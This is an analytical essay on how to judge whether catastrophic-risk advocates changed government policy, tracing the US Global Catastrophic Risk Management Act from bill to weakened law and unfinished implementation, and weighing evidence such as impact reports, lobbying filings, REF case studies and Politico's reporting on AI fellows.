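# Judging how much catastrophic-risk advocates changed government policy

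## What advocates claim, and why credit is hard to assign

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. A 2022 bill in the U.S. Congress lists as examples severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and threats from emerging technologies. Over the past two decades, a small field has formed around these risks, first in universities and later in politics. John Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the first empirical study of the field's lawyers and legal advocates, describes dozens of non-profit organisations. Some do research, some lobby legislators, and others work inside parliaments. In the UK, two or three people ran the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, and started with about £30,000.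 Foundations and donor networks pay for this work. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, recommended $2.32 million over two years for Global Shield, which presses for catastrophic-risk policy in the US and Australia.

These organisations and their funders often point to laws and government decisions as results of their work. A claimed win is a policy change that an organisation, its funder or its critics say the organisation helped to cause. One example is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which passed in December 2022 and requires federal agencies to assess and mitigate such risks. Bliss lists it with other recent legal developments and writes that the advocates took "a leading role" in many of them, but doesn't say which. Another is the UK government's March 2021 promise to review its approach to risk assessment, made "likely as a result of" a report by the parliamentary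 group's staff, according to the group's own *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*.

The last example is a new House of Lords committee, set up for a one-year inquiry into risk assessment and risk planning. The group's earlier *APPG on Future Generations impact report* counted this as its one significant impact. Founders Pledge, in *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a page recommending the group to donors, says that the group "supported" Lord Martin Rees in calling for the committee. Giving What We Can, a donation platform, says that the group "created" it. An evaluator mainly needs to find out how much the group's support contributed to the committee's creation.

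### Four terms and a pedestrian crossing

Suppose parents at a primary school want a pedestrian crossing. They collect 400 signatures, speak at two council meetings and get a story into the local paper. Some months later the council builds the crossing. The crossing is the outcome. The signatures, speeches and story are the parents' activity, and they would have been the same if the council had refused.

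The counterfactual is what would have happened if the parents had done nothing. The council's road engineer may have already scheduled a crossing for the following spring, in which case the parents got it only a few months sooner. They made a bigger difference if the council would never have planned one, because there would then be no crossing without them.

Saying that the parents contributed means that their campaign was one of the causes. Attribution also assigns an amount, which can be measured in two ways. The counterfactual percentage is the estimated probability that the change would not have happened without a given party. The attribution share is a party's part of all the outside work that drove the change, so the shares must add up to 100%. Suppose the headteacher had kept a log of near misses, and the council builds a crossing only when it has both a petition and a safety log.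 The counterfactual percentage is then 100% for the parents and also 100% for the headteacher, while the attribution shares might be 70% for the parents and 30% for the headteacher.

*APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), written by the person who ran the UK group's secretariat, reports both numbers and explains them with a similar case in which ten organisations each carry out one necessary step, so each can claim 100% counterfactual impact. Such a claim is not dishonest, but it misleads a donor who reads "100%" as sole credit.

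The example also separates three questions that impact statements tend to treat as one: whether policy changed, whether the advocate helped cause the change, and whether the change reduced the risk. A council can promise a crossing and never build it. It can build one because the engineer had scheduled it, and thank the parents out of politeness. It can also build one because the parents urged it to, but on a stretch of road where no children cross.

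Claimed wins in catastrophic-risk policy have the same weaknesses. The UK Parliament website records that the Lords committee reported on 3 December 2021 and then ceased to exist, but its existence does not show who brought it about or whether it made anyone in Britain safer. weeatquince points out that the government's promise to review risk assessment is not itself a policy change.

Founders Pledge's fundraising page *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* says that Global Shield has "driven Congressional action, leading to" an assessment of existential risks that the research institute RAND wrote for the Department of Homeland Security. The funder's 2024 impact report is more careful, saying that Global Shield held a summit in September 2024 and that RAND published the assessment afterward. But the 2022 Act had already required federal agencies to assess these risks, so the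 assessment had a cause that predated the summit. Founders Pledge may have meant work that the same people did before Global Shield existed. If so, the claim is about the Act and needs different evidence.

### The case for trained judgement

Foundations have good tools for evaluating a clinic or a job-training class, such as running a controlled experiment or copying what worked elsewhere. Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a policy researcher and former foundation official, argued that these tools are nearly useless for advocacy in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). The article rests on a comparison between two American campaigns.

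Advocates of health care reform worked for decades and spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They agreed on the outlines of a plan before taking it to presidential candidates, brought potential opponents such as small business into talks, and by 2007 had set aside tens of millions of dollars for grassroots pressure on key legislators. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010. Advocates of a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions did much the same for more than a decade. They united the large environmental groups behind a single policy, won over big companies, and had the support of a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film. Their legislation never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck".

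They call politics nonlinear because results do not grow in step with effort. Most campaigns fail, because the American system favours the status quo and there is little room on the agenda. A cause can make no progress for decades and then advance within weeks, so an evaluator who finds no results in year three cannot tell whether the campaign has failed or needs more time. Opponents also learn, so a tactic that once worked can lose its effect. Flooding Congress with phone calls was a sign of mass support until everybody did it. Even early successes can mislead, since a modest law may persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or prompt the other side to mobilise.

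When the request for a Lords committee was approved, weeatquince had just finished writing the UK parliamentary group's 2020 impact report. The approval took the group from "having almost no impact" to "having some impact", so evaluating the same work slightly earlier would have led to the opposite verdict.

Teles returned to the point in a 2023 interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, comparing advocacy to Russian roulette with a 20,000-chamber gun. Advocates must have the bullet loaded, which years of preparation help them do, but when it fires depends mostly on chance. He said people therefore "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

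Luck may explain part of a victory, and other people's work explains much of the rest. Health reform owed something to academic work at Dartmouth College on containing costs and to political organising that was not about health care. One organisation often benefits from another's work. Teles and Schmitt conclude that no successful campaign is the work of a single group, whatever the groups say, and that evaluation has to be a craft. Their model for the evaluator is the foreign intelligence analyst, who reads official statistics knowing that they have gaps, talks to insiders, discounts some of them, and learns something even from the lies. They want funders to judge whole organisations and portfolios of grants in this way more than single projects.

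Teles and Schmitt's account of the problem is more convincing than their solution, because an evaluator's trained judgement is hard for anyone else to check. If two experienced evaluators disagree about what a petition achieved, others have little besides the evaluators' reputations to help them decide who is right. Teles and Schmitt also admit that the people who know most may be biased, since advocates have a strong incentive to overstate their own importance and leaders with close personal ties tend to rate each other too kindly.

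### The reply from the Walton Family Foundation

Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King answered in the same journal with *Advocacy Isn't Soft*, written on behalf of the Walton Family Foundation, a US funder of education reform. They argue that evaluators can base their work on facts that anyone can verify. Their main example is "The Widget Effect", a 2009 report on teacher evaluation by a non-profit called the New Teacher Project, which the foundation helped to pay for. Anyone can confirm, without tacit knowledge, that the US Secretary of Education, Arne Duncan, cited the report in a speech soon after it came out.

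The foundation later built a procedure. Before the work starts, the organisation writes down its theory of change, the steps by which its activity should lead to an outcome. It then sets measures, and for each one it must specify who will act, what will change, by how much, by when, and how anyone will know. It can amend the plan during the work through a formal process. It can also describe the circumstances in its own words, which the foundation uses to interpret the findings but not to alter them. Duncan also cited a second report, produced under a 2011 grant, for which the agreed measures were press coverage followed by downloads.

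Writing the measures down in advance stops an organisation from looking around afterwards for something to call a success. But Holley, Carr and King call press coverage and downloads outcomes, and these are weak measures because neither shows that a government did anything. Duncan's speech is better evidence, since it shows that the report reached a person with power and gave that person an argument, but it does not show that any policy would have been different without the report. Teles, talking to Firetail, put report downloads among the "vanity metrics", and weeatquince complains that policy organisations routinely list meetings and newspaper mentions as impact.

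The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Teles objected to measuring for the sake of an audit, but told Firetail, "I'm not a complete measurement nihilist." *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017), a working paper for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, explains the problem more technically. An experiment needs many comparable units, such as people or villages, so that some can receive the campaign and others can go without, but a change in national policy provides only one. Naeve and colleagues reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy, all of which concerned attempts to change the behaviour of individuals or groups. They found no theory-based impact evaluations of policy advocacy.

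For a single case, they describe a different approach, which is to write out the supposed causal chain and the rival explanations, then look for evidence that would support or eliminate each. They also note that organisations often try to establish contribution rather than attribution, because few believe they were solely responsible. Comparing explanations in this way still requires judgement at every step, but the judgement is written down, so others can challenge it. That answers the main complaint against Teles and Schmitt without treating downloads as equivalent to legislation.

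### What is different about catastrophic risk

All of this applies to advocacy on schools or health care. Catastrophic risk adds other difficulties, and the worst is judging whether a policy reduced the danger. The council can compare injuries on the road in the five years before and after the crossing, but nobody can make that comparison for a supervolcano. Bliss points out that humanity by definition has no experience of events that end it, and cannot risk learning by trial and error.

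A period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a policy worked. Bliss cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, within the next century. The figure is speculative, and other researchers think the total risk from all sources is lower than that. If the estimate is right and a new law halves the chance to 1 in 60, the probability of getting through the century without such a catastrophe rises from 96.7% to 98.3%. A hundred years of safety would therefore be less than 2% more probable if the law worked than if it did nothing, a difference that an evaluator with a grant report due in two years could not detect.

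Smaller emergencies provide some evidence of whether a policy reduced catastrophic risk. The UK group drew on COVID-19 for its report on national risk management, and a country that handles an ordinary pandemic badly will presumably handle a terrible one worse. But the case that a policy reduced risk mostly has to rest on arguments about whether officials now plan for something they used to ignore, and whether the plan would work.

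Secrecy also makes credit hard to assign. Bliss interviewed 53 people and gives details of particular projects only where the participants agreed. In reviewing the UK group's record, weeatquince had to judge the government's internal risk assessment largely from the public register, and warned that much of the activity happens "behind closed doors". Founders Pledge pays for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons, which could hardly take place in public. Confidentiality can protect empty claims from scrutiny, since outsiders often have to rely on the people with the most to gain from a flattering account. It can also hide real successes, because an official who took an idea from a lobbyist has little reason to say so.

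Those people also tend to know one another. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* shows that the fund lobbied on both the Senate and House versions of the 2022 Act. Its president was Jared Brown, according to CNAS's staff biography *Jared Brown*, which orders the words in the fund's name slightly differently. Brown was at the same time director of US and international policy at the Future of Life Institute, another organisation in the field. GCRI (the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute) announced that he had earlier advised both institutes at the same time. In Britain, the charity FDSD reported that the parliamentary group's secretariat worked out of a Cambridge research centre and had informally backed FDSD's proposal for a Lords committee for future generations.

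The field is so small that two organisations' accounts may both come from the same person, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it seems. Dividing credit between them can also be somewhat arbitrary. If a lobbyist works for both, it is not obvious which one should get credit for a meeting with a senator.

Funding is also concentrated. Founders Pledge estimates that all philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the US comes to $1 million to $4 million a year, and describes itself as one of the largest funders. In 2025 it joined three other funders in a consortium on nuclear danger. Founders Pledge reports that the consortium received nearly 500 applications and chose 12 projects, for $5.44 million in total. An organisation that doubts a competitor's claimed win may be reluctant to say so, because it may well be applying to the funder that has just publicised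 that win.

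## Establishing what the government actually did

An evaluator has to find out whether a policy change happened before asking who caused it. Claimed wins are often too vague to check. "Advocates got the US government to take global catastrophes seriously" could refer to a speech, a law or a stockpile of food, so two people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

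A claim about what a government did is easier to check when it includes a date, a named official or body, an action and a document. For example, the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 and requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send four congressional committees an assessment of global catastrophic risk by 23 December 2023. A law that imposes several duties needs a separate statement for each, because a government can carry out one and ignore the rest.

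### A scale of five stages

The evaluator then works out how far the change got. A national policy can stall at any of five stages, as the parents' pedestrian crossing could have.

| Stage | At the school | What proves it for a national policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A councillor brings up the crossing at a meeting | A transcript, strategy or committee report that refers to the issue |
| Commitment | The council promises to build it | A dated promise from someone with the power to keep it |
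| Enacted text | The council votes to build it | The final law or order, as opposed to a draft |
| Implementation | Workers paint the stripes | The thing that the law demanded, such as the report, the plan or the record of spending |
| Lasting practice | New councillors have the stripes repainted years later | A second round of the same work, after the people in charge have changed |

Proof that a government reached one stage of policy change doesn't prove that it reached the next. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the report accompanying the Senate bill, cites a publication by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, for its list of current risks. The foundation could truthfully tell its donors that a Senate committee had cited it, but the citation is only a mention, and the footnote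 would be the same if Congress had dropped the idea a week later. The British government's promise in March 2021 to review its risk assessment was a commitment. A newly introduced bill is less than that because it commits only its sponsors.

### The bill that died and the law that passed

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), S. 4488, on 23 June 2022. On 3 August the homeland security committee replaced the text with a version from Portman and Senator Alex Padilla, then approved it by voice vote with ten senators present. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 13 December. It went no further, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), lists it as "died in chamber".

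Ten days later, an altered version became law. Congress enacted it inside the 2023 National Defense Authorization Act, according to an editorial note in the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* part of the U.S. Code. The defense authorization act sets policy for the armed forces, and members often attach unrelated measures to it because Congress reliably passes one every year.

An evaluator who checked only the bill tracker would wrongly conclude that the claimed win never happened. One who read only the committee's report would credit the advocates with provisions that never became law. Passing the measure as part of a huge defence law also left little record of how much support it had. The full Senate never voted on S. 4488, the committee's voice vote left no record of who was for or against it, and a senator's vote on the defence law doesn't show what that senator thought about risks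 such as supervolcanoes.

### Comparing the texts

The enacted text is in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. Comparing it with both versions of the bill shows what Congress removed and when.

| Provision | Bill as introduced, June 2022 | Committee version, August 2022 | Law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee | President sets it up within 90 days | Same, with more members | None |
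| Risk assessment | President sends it to Congress within a year, once | Within a year, then every 10 years | Same timing, but the Secretary of Homeland Security sends it |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | None |
| Forecast of changes in risk | 30 years ahead | 30 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
| Report on keeping government running | Within 180 days of the assessment | Same, with more contents | None |
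| Strategy for protecting civilians | Separate document, due within a year, public | Annex to federal emergency plans, no deadline, public | Annex, no deadline, no duty to publish |
| Implementation plan | Within 90 days of the strategy | None | None |
| Exercise | Within a year of the implementation plan | Within a year of the annex | Within a year of the annex |

The biggest loss was the interagency committee, a standing group of senior officials. A representative of the President would have chaired it with a deputy administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the disaster agency within the Department of Homeland Security. Instead, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to "coordinate with senior designees" of a long list of officials. The list hardly changed, though it lost the intelligence chiefs and the chair of the Federal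 Reserve and gained the Secretary of Transportation.

A committee has members, chairs and a reason to meet again, while a duty to coordinate could amount to little more than circulating a draft. One argument for the law's version is that Congress can more easily hold one Secretary responsible than a committee of eighteen departments and agencies. But the head of FEMA has much less influence over the Pentagon than someone speaking for the President. The law also adds a sentence, found in neither version of the bill, that limits the Secretary's new authority to coordinating and helping develop the assessments and reports.

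Congress also dropped the report, and the budget proposal that would have come with it, on whether the government could keep working through a global catastrophe. It dropped the clauses that would have made the assessment unclassified and the civilian strategy public, so outsiders can't count on seeing either.

Some of the weakening came earlier, in August, when the committee turned the civilian strategy into an annex and dropped its one-year deadline and the implementation plan. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs notes that the August text included "agency technical drafting assistance". The agencies that would have to do the work may therefore have asked for an easier timetable, though the committee doesn't say which edits were theirs. Dates like these help check an organisation's claim that it shaped the law, because the organisation should be able to name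 the version in which its suggestion first appeared.

The definitions also changed, though less obviously. The bill defined a global catastrophic threat as one that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide or lead to human extinction, but under the law the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" is enough. Officials could therefore meet part of the duty by planning for a very long blackout, for example. Such planning matters, but a blackout is not what the catastrophic-risk field usually means by a global catastrophe.

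The requirement to repeat the assessment every ten years, added in August, survived, as did a demanding set of assumptions for the civilian strategy. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that power, communications, transport, health care and water may have failed, that state and local governments are largely inoperable, and that the military is too busy fighting or otherwise unable to help much. A plan that worked under those assumptions would be a serious change in American emergency planning.

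The law authorises no money for any of this. The Congressional Budget Office found that the committee's version would not affect mandatory spending, but it did not estimate what agencies would have to spend from their ordinary budgets.

### The assessment

The Secretary's assessment was due on 23 December 2023. The public document is the RAND study, which RAND announced in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on 31 October 2024, just over ten months after the deadline. The link from the law to the study is well documented, since *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) says that the department and FEMA asked for the study to meet the Act's requirement.

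The team worked at a research centre that RAND runs for the department. They reviewed unclassified literature on the six kinds of threat that the Act gives as examples. For each, they described the likelihood, the consequences, the quality of the evidence and the options for reducing the risk. They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. The risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay level or fall, while human activity is increasing most of the other risks.

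The risk estimates vary greatly in quality. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000 per year, or about 0.2% over 30 years. Asteroids large enough to devastate the whole planet hit Earth roughly once every 10 million years. The estimates they found for nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. They give no figure for AI and call the likelihood "deeply uncertain".

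This matters because the first item the Act requires is an expert estimate of cumulative risk over the next 30 years. The study's summary contains no combined figure, and one of its headings is "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". That caution was reasonable, since a total that included the nuclear range would be almost useless to a planner. The Act also requires a comprehensive list of threats, however unlikely, but the study covers six, with "emerging technologies" narrowed to AI and synthetic biology. These choices may well have made the study better research, but they leave it incomplete as a response to the Act.

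The assessment by Willis and colleagues also isn't the government's own. They state that their results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy, and they describe the work as useful "in informing FEMA's response" to the Act, which implies that the response was still to come. They thank people from Homeland Security, FEMA and the health department in their acknowledgements, but that doesn't show whether the other departments on the Act's list took part.

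This difference is easy to miss when the story is retold. Two weeks after the release, the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. wrote in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) that the Department of Homeland Security had "published" the assessment, and called it the first by the US government. In a footnote, he quoted the correct account, which was that the department had asked RAND's centre to do the work. Someone who read only the main text would think the Secretary had fulfilled the duty.

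The Secretary may have met the duty late and in part by sending RAND's study to the four committees with a covering letter. A far from exhaustive online search in late 2026 found no such letter and no separate report. Public proof of delivery can exist for reports of this kind. For example, the government's publishing website lists the 2024 National Preparedness Report by FEMA (2024) among the reports that Congress requires. The fair entry for the catastrophic-risk assessment is "study published, submission to Congress not found". An evaluator could probably settle the matter by asking the staff of one of the four committees.

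### The annex and the exercise

The rest of the Act depends on the annex. The Secretary must add an annex containing the civilian strategy to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. Under the U.S. Code, FEMA must test that strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex's completion, and a report to Congress is due within a year of the exercise.

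The annex has no deadline, so the steps that follow it have none either. If the Secretary never finishes the annex, FEMA's exercise and the department's final report are never late. A congressional investigator would therefore find no missed deadline after December 2023. The bill as introduced would have set a fixed date for a strategy and timed each later step from the one before.

The same search found no annex, no exercise based on one and no follow-up report. They may exist unpublished, since Congress removed the duty to publish the strategy. Willis and colleagues describe their study as the foundation for these remaining duties, so in autumn 2024 the work apparently had yet to be done. They also recommend writing plans where "adequate evidence" supports the risk assessment. This is sensible, but the Act sets no such condition, and an understaffed agency could read the advice as permission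 to wait.

FEMA began a large exercise in April 2026. According to Legis1, a website that covers Congress, it tests whether federal, state and private-sector partners can coordinate a response. The exercise does not yet count as a result of the 2022 Act, because a 2006 law already directs FEMA to hold exercises in this series and nothing in the account connects this one to the Act. It would count if FEMA's after-action report named the annex and described how the strategy had performed. Legis1 also reports a finding by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, that the government has no formal system for tracking what it learns from such exercises. Even a proper test of the annex could therefore leave the next plan unchanged.

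### How the verdict depends on the stage

As of late 2026, the Act was a success judged by its enacted text, though it did less than its sponsors proposed. Implementation had produced only one study, which was late and unofficial, and there was no sign of the plans that were supposed to follow. There was not yet any lasting practice to judge. People who disagree about whether the Act was a success may agree on these facts but be judging different stages.

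The stage of policy to check is the one the claim describes. An organisation that says it helped to pass a law is describing an enacted text, which anyone can read. If it says that America is now better prepared for a catastrophe, it needs to show the annex, or at least evidence that some official plans differently because of the Act. It would be wrong to say that the Act created an interagency body to oversee these risks.

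Judging advocates on implementation is somewhat unfair, because they don't run FEMA. If advocates got Congress to require a plan, an official's failure to write it doesn't undo that work. The unmet duty also has some value, because any member of the four committees can now cite the statute when asking the Secretary where the annex is. But advocates do choose which clauses to fight for and whether to keep working after a bill passes. An organisation that takes credit for the law should also be able to explain whether it pushed for a deadline for the annex, which would have taken one line, and what it has done since 2022 to get the annex written.

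### Why a law can pass and change little

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the American political scientist Eric Patashnik, studies what happens to major reforms after Congress passes them. Airline deregulation lasted. The old regulator closed, and new and old airlines built their businesses around the new rules. But later Congresses weakened the 1986 tax reform by restoring special tax breaks. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes the politics around it, by building or dismantling institutions and by giving organised groups a reason to defend it. Policy durability is a reform's capacity to keep its effect after the people who passed it have left or lost interest.

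By this standard the Act started out weak. It created no office and gave no grants to states or contracts to companies. If the annex never appears, no organised group will lose money, and few people outside the catastrophic-risk field will notice. The work also falls to FEMA, which has many other demands on it. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) notes that FEMA assisted with 84 presidentially declared emergencies and major disasters in 2023, and describes concerns that the agency was understaffed while Congress kept adding to its responsibilities. FEMA can easily put off planning for the collapse of several kinds of infrastructure at once when it has a hurricane to respond to.

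The interagency committee might have helped, because its members would have had some stake in its survival, but it would not have been safe. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) records that around January 2025 President Trump dismissed every member of FEMA's National Advisory Council, which Congress had established by law.

Trump has also suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form. On 7 May 2026, his review council approved its final report, which recommends changes that would greatly alter the agency's disaster aid and grants. Bills in Congress range from making FEMA an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it, and the Congressional Research Service wrote in June that the outcome "remains to be seen". In late September, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum on the agency's scope. *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could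 Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the memorandum essentially redefined "emergency management".

None of this repeals the Act. PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, an unofficial copy of the statute updated on 22 September 2026, still contains the duty to write the annex. The Secretary of Homeland Security holds that duty, so it would survive even if FEMA shrank. The exercise would be more vulnerable because FEMA's administrator is responsible for it. A later test of the law will be the second assessment, due in December 2033, when the officials responsible may well have had no part in the first.

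## Gathering evidence and weighing who says what

Once an evaluator knows what a government did, the next job is to find out who influenced it. Evidence is usually plentiful, but most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

### What documents can show

An organisation's own impact report is a good place to start because it lists claims to check, often with dates and names. But it is weak evidence that those claims are true, because staff choose what to include after they know how things turned out, and donors rarely ask about bills that failed. Admissions of limited success are more believable. In its earlier report, the UK parliamentary group counted only one significant impact, and a group inclined to invent successes would probably have claimed more.

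American lobbying disclosures are more reliable, since lying on them is illegal, but they contain little. A federal filing lists the lobbyists, the bills, the chambers or agencies they contacted and a rounded dollar amount. It leaves out which officials they met and what they asked for, so two groups on opposite sides of a clause could file nearly identical forms. The filings on the 2022 Act therefore show little more than that advocates worked on it. People who spend only a small part of their time lobbying don't have to register. Britain's register covers consultants who lobby for clients, but not an organisation's own staff.

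In October 2016, the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) later claimed some credit for this in submissions to the Research Excellence Framework (REF). The REF helps decide how much public research money each British university gets. Anyone can compare the centres' claims with the committee's report.

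The MPs several times quoted Owen Cotton-Barratt, who spoke for FHI's side of the debate. They also cited a joint submission in which FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and two other organisations asked for a "Warnock-style" commission, modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. But in a footnote they credited another group, Future Advocacy, with the same suggestion. They also described a proposal from Nesta, an innovation foundation, for a body with powers like those of the old Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Warnock's inquiry disbanded after it reported, while the Royal Commission lasted about four decades. Since the MPs asked for a standing commission, their recommendation was arguably closer to Nesta's.

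The two centres read this record generously. When the report came out, the Oxford Martin School (2016), to which FHI belonged, announced that its researchers had "contributed evidence towards" it. The University of Oxford's *AI*, the later REF submission, said that Cotton-Barratt's testimony had "informed" the specific recommendation. LCFI's submission, in REF 2021's *Impact case study database*, says that the committee "agreed with Price's suggestion" (the philosopher Huw Price). The paragraph it cites doesn't name Price, but it does cite the joint submission from CSER, which he co-founded. Oxford also dated the testimony to 24 March, two months before the hearing recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). This harmless slip suggests that nobody checked the claim very closely against the transcript.

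A record like this shows what the MPs heard and chose to quote, but not what persuaded them or whether they wanted a commission before anyone testified.

Text that appears first in a proposal and then in a law can be better evidence if the wording is unusual, because two drafters are unlikely to invent the same odd threshold or make the same mistake independently. Ordinary wording proves less. The University of Oxford notes that the parliamentary group on AI quoted FHI's Allan Dafoe calling AI both a national and an international issue, then recommended "both a national and international lens". The link is direct, but hardly anyone would oppose the recommendation, and it is hard to see what a minister would do differently because of it.

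Advocates can also take their wording from the government. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues gave a parliamentary inquiry CSER's definition of extreme risks because the inquiry's first question was what "extreme risk" meant. If the phrase appeared in the final report, that would not be evidence that CSER had put it there. Dated drafts can show which side used the wording first.

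Citations have a similar problem, because an official can decide what to recommend and then look for a respectable source to cite. Oxford and Cambridge list *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that their researchers helped to write, among the research behind their influence. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, CSER's submission to the REF, a House of Lords committee cited the 2018 report in footnote 9 of one report, and a US public-private programme cited it in footnote 3 of another. Those footnotes show only that the committee and the programme had come across the research. A missing footnote also proves little, since an official who takes an idea from a private briefing has nothing to cite.

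Freedom-of-information requests are unusually valuable because they can turn up what officials wrote to each other before anyone was arguing about credit. The American law covers federal agencies but not Congress, so an evaluator could ask FEMA for its comments on the August 2022 draft of the catastrophic-risk bill but couldn't use the law to get a senator's emails. Agencies can also withhold internal deliberations, and British departments can often withhold material about how they formed a policy. If the released pages never mention an organisation, officials may have ignored it or discussed it by phone.

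### Interviews and motives

Interviews can uncover what nobody wrote down. An interviewer learns more by asking "How did this clause get into the bill?" than by asking whether a particular organisation helped, since most people will politely agree that it did. An official's account is more credible if they mention the organisation unprompted. Informed outsiders, such as journalists, staff from the other party and rival groups, have less reason to flatter anyone, but they also know less. Some will be repeating the advocate's press release, so it helps to ask how they know.

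Advocates have a reason to overstate their influence when they are raising money, but they also have reasons to understate it. A minister may want a policy to look like the government's own idea, and a lobbyist who contradicts that may lose the minister's help in future. American charities can lose their tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of what they do, so they have a reason to describe their work as education. An organisation may therefore give donors and officials different accounts of the same meeting, and an evaluator should try to get both.

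Legislators want voters to see them as the source of their policies. When a reporter asked about outside influence on AI bills in 2023, a spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that the senator "is the decider of the policy". Senator Richard Blumenthal's office said that he makes "his own, independent decisions". Both statements may be true, but they are weak evidence because any senator's office would have said the same thing either way.

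Officials tend to be generous, because they lose little by writing a kind letter. Cora Govett, a deputy director in the British department that set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, wrote one for LCFI's REF submission, saying that LCFI's director, Stephen Cave, had "heavily shaped" the new body's early programme of work. Her letter is better evidence than most, because she was in a position to know and she mentions roundtables and a discussion paper that an evaluator could look up. But she doesn't say what her team would have done without Cave, and LCFI acknowledged being "one of many organisations lobbying" for such a body.

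It helps to ask what a witness would have said if the advocate had made no difference. A grateful official would still have written a letter, but probably a vaguer one, so the details in the letter are stronger evidence than the praise. Statements against the speaker's own interest are stronger still. If a senator's aide admits that a lobbyist drafted the clause the senator is proudest of, the aide is probably telling the truth.

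### When critics claim that advocates are powerful

Opponents can inflate an organisation's influence too. A powerful adversary makes a better news story and can help to rally the other side.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation, and another worked for Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, and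 that licensing would entrench the largest companies.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or select people for their views on long-term AI risk. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science.

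The replies need the same scrutiny as the accusations. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". In a document last updated in August 2022, it said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity. People have a reason to make a fellowship sound important when they describe it to applicants, and modest when a reporter asks about conflicts of interest.

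Politico documents the money and the placements well, but doesn't trace any provision of a bill to a fellow. The article also contains a rival explanation for the licensing proposal, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been urging Congress to license AI developers. Researchers outside Horizon had been doing the same. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed several people a licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

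That email is the best evidence in the article, because Alstott didn't write it for the public, but it shows only that staffers received the plan. An evaluator could compare the plan, clause by clause, with the framework that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley released. Politico also quotes Senator Mitt Romney, who said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politico presents this as proof that the testimony had affected him, but "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened.

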